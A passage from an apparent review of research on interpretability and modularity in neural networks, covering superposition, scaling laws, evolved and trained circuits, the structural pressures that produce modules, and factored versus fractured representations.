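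The exponent also does not uniquely identify this mechanism. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), a different toy model with superposition had a fitted exponent of 1.30, so doubling the width cuts the loss by 59 per cent rather than 50. Other theories derive scaling laws from the order in which models learn common and rare skills, without assuming any interference.

A follow-up, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, splits the loss into contributions from training time $\tau$, width $m$ and depth $\ell$ (the number of layers), plus a remainder $L_0$ that no model can remove:

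$$L - L_0 = A\,\tau^{-1/3} + B\,m^{-1} + C\,\ell^{-1}$$

The formula fits two families of language models, Pythia and Chinchilla, when the constants $A$, $B$ and $C$ are chosen to match the data, but Pythia covers too narrow a range of sizes to test the width and depth terms well. For a model that makes the best use of its computing budget, the formula implies that half of the loss that further scaling could remove comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth. The theory links interference to width, so even if it is right, interference accounts for only a third of that loss.

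Liu and Gore attribute the depth term to layers that make similar small corrections, whose errors average out like repeated measurements of the same quantity. If they are right, layers duplicate much of one another's work instead of dividing it into stages. They acknowledge that the theory needs further verification, and a curve fitted to the total loss cannot show what any particular layer does.

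### What extra width does

A wider network has more room for each feature, but it can also use that room to represent more features. The table shows both effects for random directions when each feature is present in one of every 5,000 inputs.

| Features represented | Width | Typical overlap of a pair | Features present at once | Typical interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.10 |
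| 50,000 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.10 |

Doubling the width reduces interference between features if their number stays at 50,000. If the number of features also doubles, any two overlap less than before, but twice as many are present at once, so the total interference is unchanged. There are still 50 features per dimension, so individual neurons are no easier to interpret, and people have twice as many features to identify.

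In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which had many more features available than dimensions, doubling the width doubled the number of features learned, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same. But one of their working definitions of a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, which implies that overlap should eventually disappear. Whether it does depends on whether networks become wide enough to give every useful feature its own neuron. Ordinary text refers to a vast number of people, places and facts, each of them rare, so networks could have to become much wider before that happens. Some polysemantic neurons could remain even then, because random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron and training may not separate them.

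In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that larger models do spend their extra capacity on rarer tasks. They trained networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 tasks and kept each network's directions perpendicular, so superposition plays no part. The best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to it. Suppose a common task makes up 99 per cent of the data, a rare one makes up 1 per cent, and each task's features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The network keeps nine features of the common task before it keeps any of the rare one.

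A small network also forgets the rare task between examples. Huang and colleagues use "interference" to mean that training on one task undoes what the network learned from another, which is different from overlap between stored features. In one experiment, they withheld a rare task for a set number of steps and then supplied the missing examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next. Wider networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks produced weaker updates and what the networks learned from the rare task could build up.

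The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. One task was to compare tokens by a hidden ordering. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and these models also did well on pairs they had not seen. In the neurons most important for this task, the researchers compared the direction of updates from other text with the direction that would improve performance on the task. The average similarity was 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and almost zero in one with a billion. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the values varied widely in the smaller model and random directions are closer to perpendicular in larger spaces anyway.

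In models that had learned the comparison task, the hidden ordering lay along a single direction in the first layer's residual stream. This is encouraging for legibility in one respect, because even a rare function can have a simple representation. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had invented the task. Someone inspecting an ordinary model would first have to discover its rare functions, and a larger model would have more of them.

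### Whether complex networks can be taken apart

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the complexity that makes neural networks powerful also makes them opaque, so researchers should not expect to reduce capable networks to understandable parts. They compare networks to the weather and the brain, where huge numbers of components affect one another through weak, non-linear connections. Meteorologists do not forecast by following individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

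They also argue that an advanced model probably cannot be compressed into an explanation that a person can hold in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a description that short captured what the model does, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A summary of the main patterns would leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and failures that matter for safety often occur in those cases. The findings on rare tasks give this argument some support, because much of what bigger models add is the ability to do rare tasks.

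The compression argument rules out a short explanation of the whole model, but not a long one that people can use a piece at a time. If ten of a model's 50,000 features are active on an input, a person checking that input needs to read only the explanations of those ten. The comparison with complex systems is also inconclusive, because Simon studied organisms and economies and concluded that such systems usually consist of nearly separate subsystems.

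Overlapping features may also be separable. If researchers know the direction that represents each feature, and few features are present at once, they can often work out which ones are present. Shi and colleagues report that for suitable sets of directions, the width needed for exact recovery grows roughly in proportion to the number of features present, and only logarithmically with the total number stored. In the 50-neuron network trained on the fourth power of the error, no neuron was specialised, but researchers could still decipher the shared code. When they transferred one feature's activation pattern to another feature's neurons, the largest output moved to that other feature in every pair they tested.

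Recovering features can fail even when their directions are known. Three features at 120 degrees to one another cancel out if all are present equally, so no method can tell whether all three are present or none are. In a real model the directions are also unknown, and sparse autoencoders have had mixed success finding them. On several common tests, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, so a good score may not mean that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

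Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is stronger for computations than for features, because a list of a network's features does not explain how the network uses them. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months identifying the components behind one task. Those components explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. But Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering as an alternative, which detects and alters properties such as honesty through patterns of activity across many neurons. This works only if people can recognise the meanings of some of those patterns, so their argument counts against readable neurons and circuits more than against legibility in general.

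## Small networks and the pressures that produce modules

Scarcity can favour either separation or overlap, so researchers cannot tell from theory alone which one a network will learn. With small networks, they can change one pressure, hold the rest fixed, and compare dozens of copies from each condition. Some of these experiments use gradient descent. Others use simulated evolution, in which a program generates a population of random designs, scores them, copies the better ones with random mutations, and repeats this for thousands of generations.

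### Selection for performance alone

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an electronic circuit evolved to output one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. The circuit could use 100 logic cells in one corner of a chip that software can rewire. It had no clock to time the tones, and each cell reacts within five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. The score depended only on the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, so it didn't reward any particular form of circuit. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages.

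Thompson then ablated the circuit by fixing the outputs of as many cells as he could without affecting its behaviour. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no connected path to the output. One of them sent its output to no other cell, yet fixing its output severely damaged the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. When he loaded the same design into a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent.

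The wiring was not modular, which did not surprise Thompson, since nothing in the set-up favoured modules. Human engineers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact because they could not otherwise predict its behaviour, but evolution does not depend on such predictions. The circuit performed well but was hard to understand, because even a complete wiring diagram left out some of the interactions that made it work. It is weaker evidence about modularity, because telling two tones apart has no obvious subtasks that could be assigned to separate modules.

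Tasks that do divide into parts are a fairer test. *Facilitated Variation* describes circuits that evolved to compute simple logical functions, scored by the fraction of input combinations they got right. One such goal is to report whether the two inputs in either of two pairs differ. A person would build one comparison unit for each pair and join the two outputs. Evolution towards a fixed goal like this produced circuits without that division. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reports that even when simulated evolution starts from a modular design, it tends to drift away from it, because non-modular solutions are more numerous and usually closer to optimal.

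### Goals that change

Evolution can produce modules without any reward for structure if successive goals share subproblems. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) switched between goals that combined the same subproblems differently. For example, a circuit that had to report whether either pair of inputs differed might later have to report whether both did. If the circuit compares each pair in a separate unit, only its final step needs to change. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated switching leads the population to networks that need few changes to go from a good solution for one goal to a good solution for another, and that these networks are modular. This is still pressure for capability, because selection rewards only correct answers, though on a changing series of tasks.

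The effect is fragile. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that it appears only at certain rates of change and does not appear in some types of network. The goals also have to keep the same subproblems while combining them in different ways over time, and it is unclear how many natural environments change like that.

Modular networks can also evolve without becoming common. In *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018) evolved networks of ten genes that switch one another on and off. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that returned to a target pattern of activity after random disturbances. The researchers then added a second target pattern, in which five genes kept their states and the other five reversed. Modular networks emerged in some versions of the experiment but remained relatively rare in the population. When the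 researchers took good non-modular networks and deleted every connection between the two groups of genes, fitness often rose. Better modular solutions therefore existed, but evolution had not found them, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain.

Modularity depended more on how the search worked than on how well the networks performed. The final modularity score $Q$ was 0.20 when parent networks could not exchange genes and 0.34 when they exchanged genes in a way that kept the two groups intact, yet the best fitness hardly differed (0.948 and 0.949). With a greedier selection rule that always preserved the ten best networks, modularity fell after the second pattern was introduced.

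This model also contains a structural pressure that is easy to overlook. When a gene mutates, it loses a connection with probability

$$\frac{4r}{4r + N - r}$$

and otherwise gains one, where $r$ is the number of genes already regulating it and $N$ is the total number. With ten genes, the two outcomes are equally likely at $r = 2$, so mutation pulls every gene towards two incoming connections out of a possible ten. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that such sparseness amplifies the modularity that comes from selection for several patterns. Mutations can favour sparse networks without any explicit bias about the number of connections, too. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular goals led to modular networks when mutations multiplied connection strengths by random numbers, but not when they added random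 amounts. Multiplication leaves a connection near zero close to zero, so weak connections tend to stay weak.

### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalised connections. Their networks had to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image both contained a pattern from a target set. In 50 runs, selection depended only on accuracy over all 256 possible images. In another 50, it also favoured shorter wiring, but this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

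| Result | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy of the best network | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity, $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with neurons that solve each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt when "both halves" became "either half" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt to the reverse change | 222.5 | 12 |

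The last two rows come from further runs that started with perfectly accurate networks, so the faster adaptation was not due to better initial performance.

Clune and colleagues also searched for the most accurate network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks throughout this range, including non-modular ones with high connection costs, so selecting only for accuracy did not push a population towards modularity. Nearly all the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular. The connection cost also improved accuracy, perhaps because networks with fewer connections have fewer parameters to tune. However, the evolutionary search often got stuck, and a better search might have reached perfect accuracy without the cost.

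The effect held under several variations. Penalizing the number of connections worked about as well as penalizing their length, and $Q$ was still 0.35 after the researchers scrambled the positions of the inputs. Combining the penalty with changing goals produced more modularity than either did alone. But the penalty also raised $Q$, though by less, when the task was to report whether any four of the eight pixels were black, which does not divide into halves. A connection penalty can therefore group the wiring even when there are no separate subproblems for the groups to solve.

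Pressure to use fewer parts does not always favour modules, either. In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, evolving logic circuits towards a constant goal produced the smallest perfect circuit, which had 11 gates and was not modular. Sharing a gate between two subproblems removes the need for a second gate, so a limit on gates can encourage sharing where a limit on connections would discourage it.

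The kind of penalty on connections matters in trained networks as well. *Growing Brains* (2023) assigned positions in space to the neurons of a recurrent network, one whose activations feed back into it at the next time step. A penalty that grew with the length of connections produced functional modules that were also clustered in space. An L1 penalty, which depends on the absolute size of each weight but not on the connection's length, produced a sparse and accurate network without spatial modules. That network could still have had groups of densely connected neurons, because an L1 penalty does not favor keeping a group's neurons close together.

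### Clusters and masks in trained networks

Gradient descent might find modules that evolution misses, because it adjusts every weight at once. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, a paper they later replaced with two others, Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers on small images and then deleted 90 per cent of the weights. They sorted each network's neurons into four clusters and computed the n-cut. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered the shuffled copies. They also trained some networks with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training.

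| Training images | Shuffled copies, no dropout | Trained and pruned | Trained with dropout and pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.04 | 2.00 | 1.84 |
| Clothing | 1.99 | 1.88 | 1.73 |
| Objects and animals | 2.00 | 2.06 | 1.84 |
| Random pixels, memorised | 2.01 | 1.88 | did not memorise |

With four clusters, an n-cut of 2 means that on average half of each cluster's connection weight leads outside it. Untrained networks scored between 2.3 and 2.45. Training and pruning lowered the score, making the networks more modular, but most of the drop came from having fewer connections, since shuffled copies scored nearly as low. Filan and colleagues described the trained networks as still rather monolithic. Networks trained on objects and animals, the hardest of the real images, were on average less clusterable than their shuffled copies unless they were trained with dropout.

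Networks that memorised random images became as clusterable as networks that learned to recognise clothing, and this is the result that fits least well with the idea that modules mirror the structure of a task. For a given dataset and training method, n-cut was roughly independent of accuracy, so more accurate networks were not more clusterable.

Clusters of weights also do not show what the weights do. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for functions directly. They trained a network normally, froze its weights, and learned a mask for each subtask, which specifies which weights to keep and which to delete. Each mask had to keep as few weights as possible while preserving performance on its subtask. If the masks for two subtasks keep different weights, the network uses different parts for those subtasks.

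Researchers trained neural networks to add or multiply two numbers, with an extra input specifying the operation. They then identified which weights each operation used. The two operations shared many weights near the inputs and outputs but fewer in between, so they were partly separate. When the researchers kept only the weights for addition, a simple feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. A recurrent network tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

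Other networks had to compute $a + b$ and $c + d$ from separate inputs and send the answers to separate outputs. An efficient design would use one adding module for both sums. The researchers gave a feedforward network one pair at a time, so it could have reused the module without confusing the sums, but it learned addition separately for each pair. Removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum from 100 to 20 per cent but left accuracy on the second at 94 per cent, and removing the weights for the second had the opposite effect. The split was cleaner in a recurrent network, where the corresponding accuracies were 2 and 100 per cent.

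This is a double dissociation, and it arose without any penalty on connections during training, so pressure to become more capable can produce functional modularity by itself. But the separation followed the location of the inputs and outputs rather than the kind of computation. Two different operations with shared inputs overlapped more than two identical operations with separate inputs. Csordás and colleagues argue that routing different data to a common module is hard in ordinary networks because the same weights must both move and transform information. This kind of modularity only partly helps someone trying to understand the network, since each copy of a function needs its own explanation.

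### Too few neurons for too many tasks

A limit on the number of neurons is a structural pressure, but it has little effect until the tasks become demanding. The two halves of Béna and Goodman's digit network specialised more when neurons and connections were scarce. This held across the architectures they tried, though the amount of specialisation differed. Specialisation also changed between time steps, depending on when information arrived and how much could pass between the halves. A single score for a network can therefore miss specialisation that lasts only briefly.

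The researchers had defined those two halves in advance, whereas Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, let groups form during training. They trained recurrent networks on up to 20 tasks involving memory, decisions and classification, and measured $Q$ on the learned weights. In networks with 64 or 32 neurons, modularity had no apparent relation to the number of tasks. In networks with 25 or 16 neurons, it rose with the number of tasks. Those small networks also performed worse, so the extra modularity came with overload rather than greater competence.

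More varied tasks demand more capability from a network, but in these experiments they promoted modules only when the network was too small to handle them easily. Larger models may never meet that condition if developers increase network size along with the variety of tasks.

The order of learning and growth also affected modularity. Wu and Gu started some networks with no connections and added ten after every 500 batches of training until there were 800. These networks became more modular than those that started with all 800. In the full study, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (2026), Wu and colleagues compared learning one task, learning many at once, and learning many in sequence. Sequential learning produced the most modular networks, which also kept their performance better after pruning. These modularity scores describe wiring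 and can miss functional separation. Saha and colleagues found modules in similar recurrent networks that could not be detected by examining neurons one at a time.

### Noise that grows with activity

Biological neurons are unreliable, and their activity usually varies more when it is high. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) tested whether similar noise would separate the functions of an artificial network. The network received four numbers and had to apply a different curve to each, so the ideal solution had four independent channels. During training, the researchers added random noise to each hidden neuron's activation $h$, with variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$.

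Without noise, the network mixed the four inputs in its early layers and separated them again later. Noise of constant size ($\alpha = 0$) did not change this. When the noise grew with activity ($\alpha = 1$ or 2), four separate groups of connections emerged. The expected increase in squared error from noise in a single hidden layer explains part of the difference:

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{j,i} W_{ji}^2\,|h_i|^\alpha$$

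Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $W_{ji}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $i$ to output $j$. If $\alpha$ is zero, the activations drop out, leaving the usual penalty on squared weights, which does not distinguish separate functions from mixed ones. If $\alpha$ is larger, the network does better when its most active neurons have weak outgoing connections. Hidden neurons can reduce this penalty by responding to one input and staying inactive otherwise. The neurons' non-linearity seems essential, because noise with $\alpha = 2$ produced no modules in a purely linear network.

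Noise is hard to classify as one kind of pressure. The network is trained only to give accurate answers, but it must do so with unreliable parts, and in the formula this requirement becomes a penalty on weights and activations. Qian and colleagues replaced the noise with a penalty of this form and again obtained modules. Noise therefore acts as structural pressure, even when the training objective includes no explicit penalty.

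Their result may also explain why dropout made networks more modular in the clustering experiments, both before and after pruning. Filan and colleagues had expected the opposite, since dropout encourages each neuron to rely on many others. Dropout is noise with $\alpha = 2$, because deleting an activation of size 4 changes it twice as much as deleting one of size 2, which makes the variance four times as large. However, dropout made little difference to the clusters when the networks failed to learn random images, so noise did not create clusters without learning.

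Stronger noise made the modules clearer but raised the test error, and Qian and colleagues chose a noise level that roughly balanced the two. They also found that the amount of data needed for modules to emerge grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. If ten sample values per part were enough, four parts would need 10,000 examples and eight would need 100 million. Networks learned related tasks from less data and coped better with unfamiliar combinations of inputs, but only once they had modules.

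### Penalties on weights

*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between training with and without structural pressure. Its networks had three hidden layers of 300 neurons. Given two binary numbers, $a$ and $b$, they had to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ at the same time, with a separate group of outputs for each. In some runs the loss included an L1 penalty.

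To measure specialisation, the researchers removed each weight in turn, or estimated the effect of doing so, and recorded how much each of the five outputs changed. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to task $r$, its score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{5} p_r^2 - \tfrac15}{1 - \tfrac15}$$

A weight scores 0 if it matters equally to all five tasks, 0.375 if it matters equally to only two, and 1 if it matters to only one. A layer's modularity score $M$ is the average of these scores over its most important weights, with more important weights counting for more.

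Without the penalty, $M$ rose only modestly between 1,000 and 5,000 passes through the data, and finished at 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 in the three layers. With a penalty of medium strength, it rose from 0.516 to 0.883 in the deepest layer. Doubling the penalty gave almost the same final score. The first layer stayed mostly shared under every setting, which makes sense because all five tasks begin with the same two numbers.

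A penalty on squared weights worked less well. It shrinks large weights but rarely removes small ones, while an L1 penalty can push unneeded weights to zero. Shi, Ouyang and Qian support this explanation with a proof for a simplified linear model. The proof requires the features for different tasks to be distinct enough and does not cover the full training process.

They then tested whether the parts they had found would work in a new arrangement. They fed the output of the addition part, together with $a$, into the multiplication part to compute $a(a+b)$. With medium and strong penalties, the combined parts matched or beat the full network on that task without further training. The combination also worked without a penalty, but the parts were larger and more diffuse. The network had learned reusable operations, although the researchers connected them, a step that Csordás and colleagues found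 ordinary networks fail to learn.

The high specialisation score in the deepest layer may partly reflect the tasks' separate outputs rather than their different kinds of arithmetic, because Csordás and colleagues had found that weights separate according to where information enters and leaves. The comparison with the unpenalised networks is still informative, because they had the same separate outputs and specialised much less.

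### Which pressures are enough alone

Rewarding accuracy on a fixed set of tasks rarely produced modules. It sometimes separated functions that had their own inputs and outputs, but the evolved circuits and the networks for the pixel task did not become modular, and the arithmetic networks still shared most of their weights. The strongest evidence that capability pressure alone can produce modules comes from changing goals, which worked only when the goals kept the same subproblems and changed at a suitable rate.

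A penalty on connections, noise that grows with activity, and L1 regularization each produced modules even when the goals stayed fixed. The modules had separate functions only when the task had separable parts, although in the pixel experiment the connection penalty grouped the wiring somewhat even when the task did not. Limiting the number of neurons is less reliable, because its effect depends on how much of the network's capacity the tasks need.

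Developers of large models commonly use weight decay, which usually resembles the penalty on squared weights, one of the least promising pressures for producing modules. Routine training is therefore unlikely to separate functions merely because it includes some structural pressure. But the small networks were trained on at most a few dozen tasks, far fewer than ordinary text contains for a language model, so results from them cannot establish whether that variety has the same effect as changing goals. Researchers can test structural pressure at a larger scale using language models trained with most of their weights at zero.

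## Training experiments where the ideal structure is known

The experiments on evolved circuits and arithmetic networks mostly measured modularity without a known ideal structure for comparison. Two more recent lines of work have one. In the first, researchers built the training data out of separate parts, so they could calculate how a well-organised network would represent it. In the second, they already had a well-organised network and trained another to do the same job. The results give opposite impressions. Transformers found the hidden parts of their data without a training penalty to shape their structure, while networks that learned to draw a skull drew it almost perfectly using disorganised, mismatched internal parts.

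### Five hidden processes in one stream of tokens

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the combined output of five random processes. Each process has a hidden state that can change at every step, and it emits a symbol that partly reveals that state. Three of the processes have three symbols each and two have four, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations. Each combination is a single numbered token. Tokens 345 and 346 might differ in only one of their five symbols, but the input doesn't show which symbols they share. The network can learn about the five processes only from how tokens follow one another.

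Good prediction requires an estimate of the hidden states. For a process with three possible states, the estimate is three probabilities that add up to 1, so two numbers are enough. Two numbers also describe the more unusual states of the four-symbol processes. A network could therefore keep five separate estimates in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. This is a factored representation, in which each independent aspect of the world has its own subspace. The network could instead keep a joint representation, which tracks every combination of states and needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. With ten three-state processes, the factored form needs 20 dimensions and the joint form needs 59,048.

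The ten dimensions lose no information as long as the probability of any combination of states is the product of the separate probabilities:

$$P(s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4, s_5) = P(s_1)\,P(s_2)\,P(s_3)\,P(s_4)\,P(s_5)$$

Shai and colleagues prove that estimates of this form stay in this form if each new token allows every estimate to be updated separately. The processes can influence one another, as long as they do so through the symbols they emit.

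The main model had four layers and a residual stream of 120 dimensions. The researchers counted how many dimensions were needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation in its activations. By this measure, a joint representation would need 135 dimensions and a factored one would need 10. The count started at about 100, dipped below 10 early in training, and settled at 11. The subspaces for the five processes were nearly perpendicular. When the researchers varied one process at a time, the dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, compared with 12 when the subspaces were counted together, so they shared few directions. In another experiment, each process depended on the symbols of the processes before it, and the count fell to 10.

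The network learned the factored representation with a stream of 120 dimensions, which has no room for the full joint representation, and also with one of 480. Lack of space therefore does not explain the factoring. Training used no weight decay, and both representations predict equally well when the processes are independent, so the loss did not favour the smaller one. The bias towards factoring must come from the way gradient descent trains these networks. It was weaker in recurrent networks, though one with a width of 64 still used only about 16 dimensions, far fewer than a joint representation would need.

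These parts are directions in the residual stream, and each can involve every neuron. Shai and colleagues identified them by locating where the network represented information. A double dissociation would be stronger evidence of functional modularity, in which erasing each subspace spoils predictions about one process and leaves predictions about the other four intact. The researchers could interpret the subspaces because they had designed the processes and could calculate what shape each set of estimates should form. Nobody has a list of the underlying processes for an ordinary language model, and the researchers acknowledge that finding the subspaces without one will require new tools.

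### When the parts are not quite independent

Most things in the world are not fully independent, so the researchers also broke the independence by replacing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tokens with random ones, without marking which ones were replaced. This makes the estimates depend on one another, as a smaller example shows.

Suppose there are two processes, each equally likely to be on or off, and a genuine token reveals both states. One token in five is random. A token now arrives which indicates that both are on. There is an 80 per cent chance that it is genuine and a 20 per cent chance that it is worthless, which gives these probabilities:

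| | Correct probability | Product of separate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Only the first on | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Only the second on | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both off | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Each process is on with probability 0.90, so a network that tracks them separately multiplies 0.90 by 0.90 and gets the probabilities of the combinations slightly wrong. The error grows if later evidence shows that the first process was off. The token must then have been random, so the probability that the second process was on should drop to 0.50, but a network with separate estimates would leave it at 0.90.

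Shai and colleagues tested noise levels from 0.1 to 50 per cent. At every level, the transformer's representation first collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps, even though this factored form predicted less accurately than a joint one could. It then expanded into more dimensions as the loss continued to fall. With up to 5 per cent noise, the final representation was almost the same as without noise. From 10 per cent upwards, the number of dimensions grew with the noise, but the representation stayed closer to the factored form than to the joint one.

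The researchers interpret the early collapse as a bias towards factoring. A simpler explanation is that separate estimates account for most of the achievable improvement, so gradient descent learns them first and the correlations later. On either account, the pressure to perform better produced a factored representation while the network was still poor at the task, then eroded it as the network improved. A model whose training stopped early could therefore look more factored than a better one.

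The erosion may not make the network much harder to understand. The extra dimensions could record the correlations neatly alongside the original ten, or they could replace the separate estimates with something more tangled, and counting dimensions can't distinguish the two. Large models also can hardly avoid factoring most of what they learn. Thirty three-state processes would need 60 dimensions in factored form and about 200 trillion in joint form, and Shai and colleagues expect this to put extreme pressure on frontier models to factor. But a model could still track a correlated pair jointly wherever the correlation matters enough, since that takes only eight dimensions instead of four.

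### The same picture from two networks

The contrary evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and received a new set of mutated offspring. Users could publish pictures they liked for others to breed from. They didn't have to aim for a particular result, and the lineage that led to a picture of a skull passed through quite different pictures.

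A small neural network generates each picture. It receives a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input it can receive. Recording any neuron's activation at every pixel likewise produces a picture of everything that neuron does. A language model has far too many possible inputs to be viewed this way.

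Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took networks that generate pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rewrote each as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then gave each layered network new random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce its picture. A well-organised solution must exist among the possible weights, because the original network is one. The trained networks' pictures looked identical to the originals.

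In the Picbreeder skull, the neuron pictures become left-right symmetric in the early layers and stay that way. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network has only 24 distinct neuron pictures. In the gradient-trained skull, the neurons form a patchwork of irregular patterns. That network learned to draw the left and right sides separately, and they match only in the final output.

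Kumar and colleagues also ran weight sweeps, in which they gradually changed one weight and redrew the picture. Sweeping some weights in the Picbreeder skull network widened the mouth or closed one eye, and sweeping one in the Picbreeder apple network swung the stem around without altering the fruit. Sweeping weights in the trained networks usually broke the symmetry and smeared the picture. In the trained apple network, a weight that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

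They call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one concept, such as the shape of half a skull, in several disconnected, duplicate pieces. It is entangled because things that ought to vary independently, such as the fruit and its stem, affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which represents each concept once and keeps unrelated concepts separate. They hypothesize that training towards a fixed objective, as deep learning usually does, tends to produce fractured entangled representations, and that this can't be detected from how well the network meets the objective.

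### Objections to the comparison

Three pictures and a few small networks are a narrow basis for a general hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues tested some of the more specific objections. One was that the design of Picbreeder networks might favour evolution over gradient descent, because they mix unusual activation functions, including sine waves and bell curves. For example, a single bell-curve neuron centred on the middle of the picture is automatically symmetrical. However, networks with ordinary ReLU neurons were also disorganised after training.

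The trained networks might also be orderly along directions that combine several neurons, as Shai and colleagues' transformers were. Kumar and colleagues redrew the skull network's activations along the directions of greatest variation, and the pictures were only slightly more organised. They also changed groups of weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how one divides the space into neurons. The Picbreeder skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained skull still lost its structure. These results make such hidden order less likely, though they don't rule out every possible set of directions.

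Differences in search history are harder to rule out as an explanation. Picbreeder's networks start small and occasionally gain neurons and connections. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before any picture resembled a skull, and later pictures inherited it. The evolutionary algorithm alone does not explain the result. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which the same algorithm evolved networks towards fixed target pictures without people choosing, and the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. The human users' changing aims may matter more, which would fit Kashtan and Alon's finding that circuits become modular when goals change but keep the same subproblems.

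Breeding also favours networks that do well on weight sweeps. A lineage survives only if mutated copies of its networks produce pictures that people want to keep, and a mutation is often a change to a weight. Gradient descent optimises only the current picture. This difference makes the sweeps a less fair comparison of training methods, but it doesn't undermine the main point that two networks can have the same outputs and very different internal structures.

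A rerun of Picbreeder could separate some of these causes. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of the site in which AI agents choose the pictures. The goal was to recreate the conditions for open-ended discovery, not to match the quality of the original representations.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a score instead of judging by eye. They changed each non-zero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull. The score was the fraction of weights for which it did. They then looked for conditions under which gradient descent would produce networks that scored well. Whenever two neurons in a layer had very similar activation pictures, their method removed one and retrained the rest, and it did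 this repeatedly. In one case this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left neurons with clearer, more symmetrical pictures. Networks cut to the same number of weights by standard pruning methods scored zero on all three pictures, so which connections remained mattered more than how many. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and the score dropped quickly with more or fewer.

Gradient descent can therefore reach partly organised solutions if structural pressure removes the duplicates and the depth is right. Do and colleagues go further and argue that larger networks are less likely to find them. For a target made of $P$ simple parts and a network of width $W$ with $L$ layers, they estimate that organised solutions make up at most this share of all accurate ones:

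$$\frac{W!}{(W-P)!\;W^{P(L-1)}}$$

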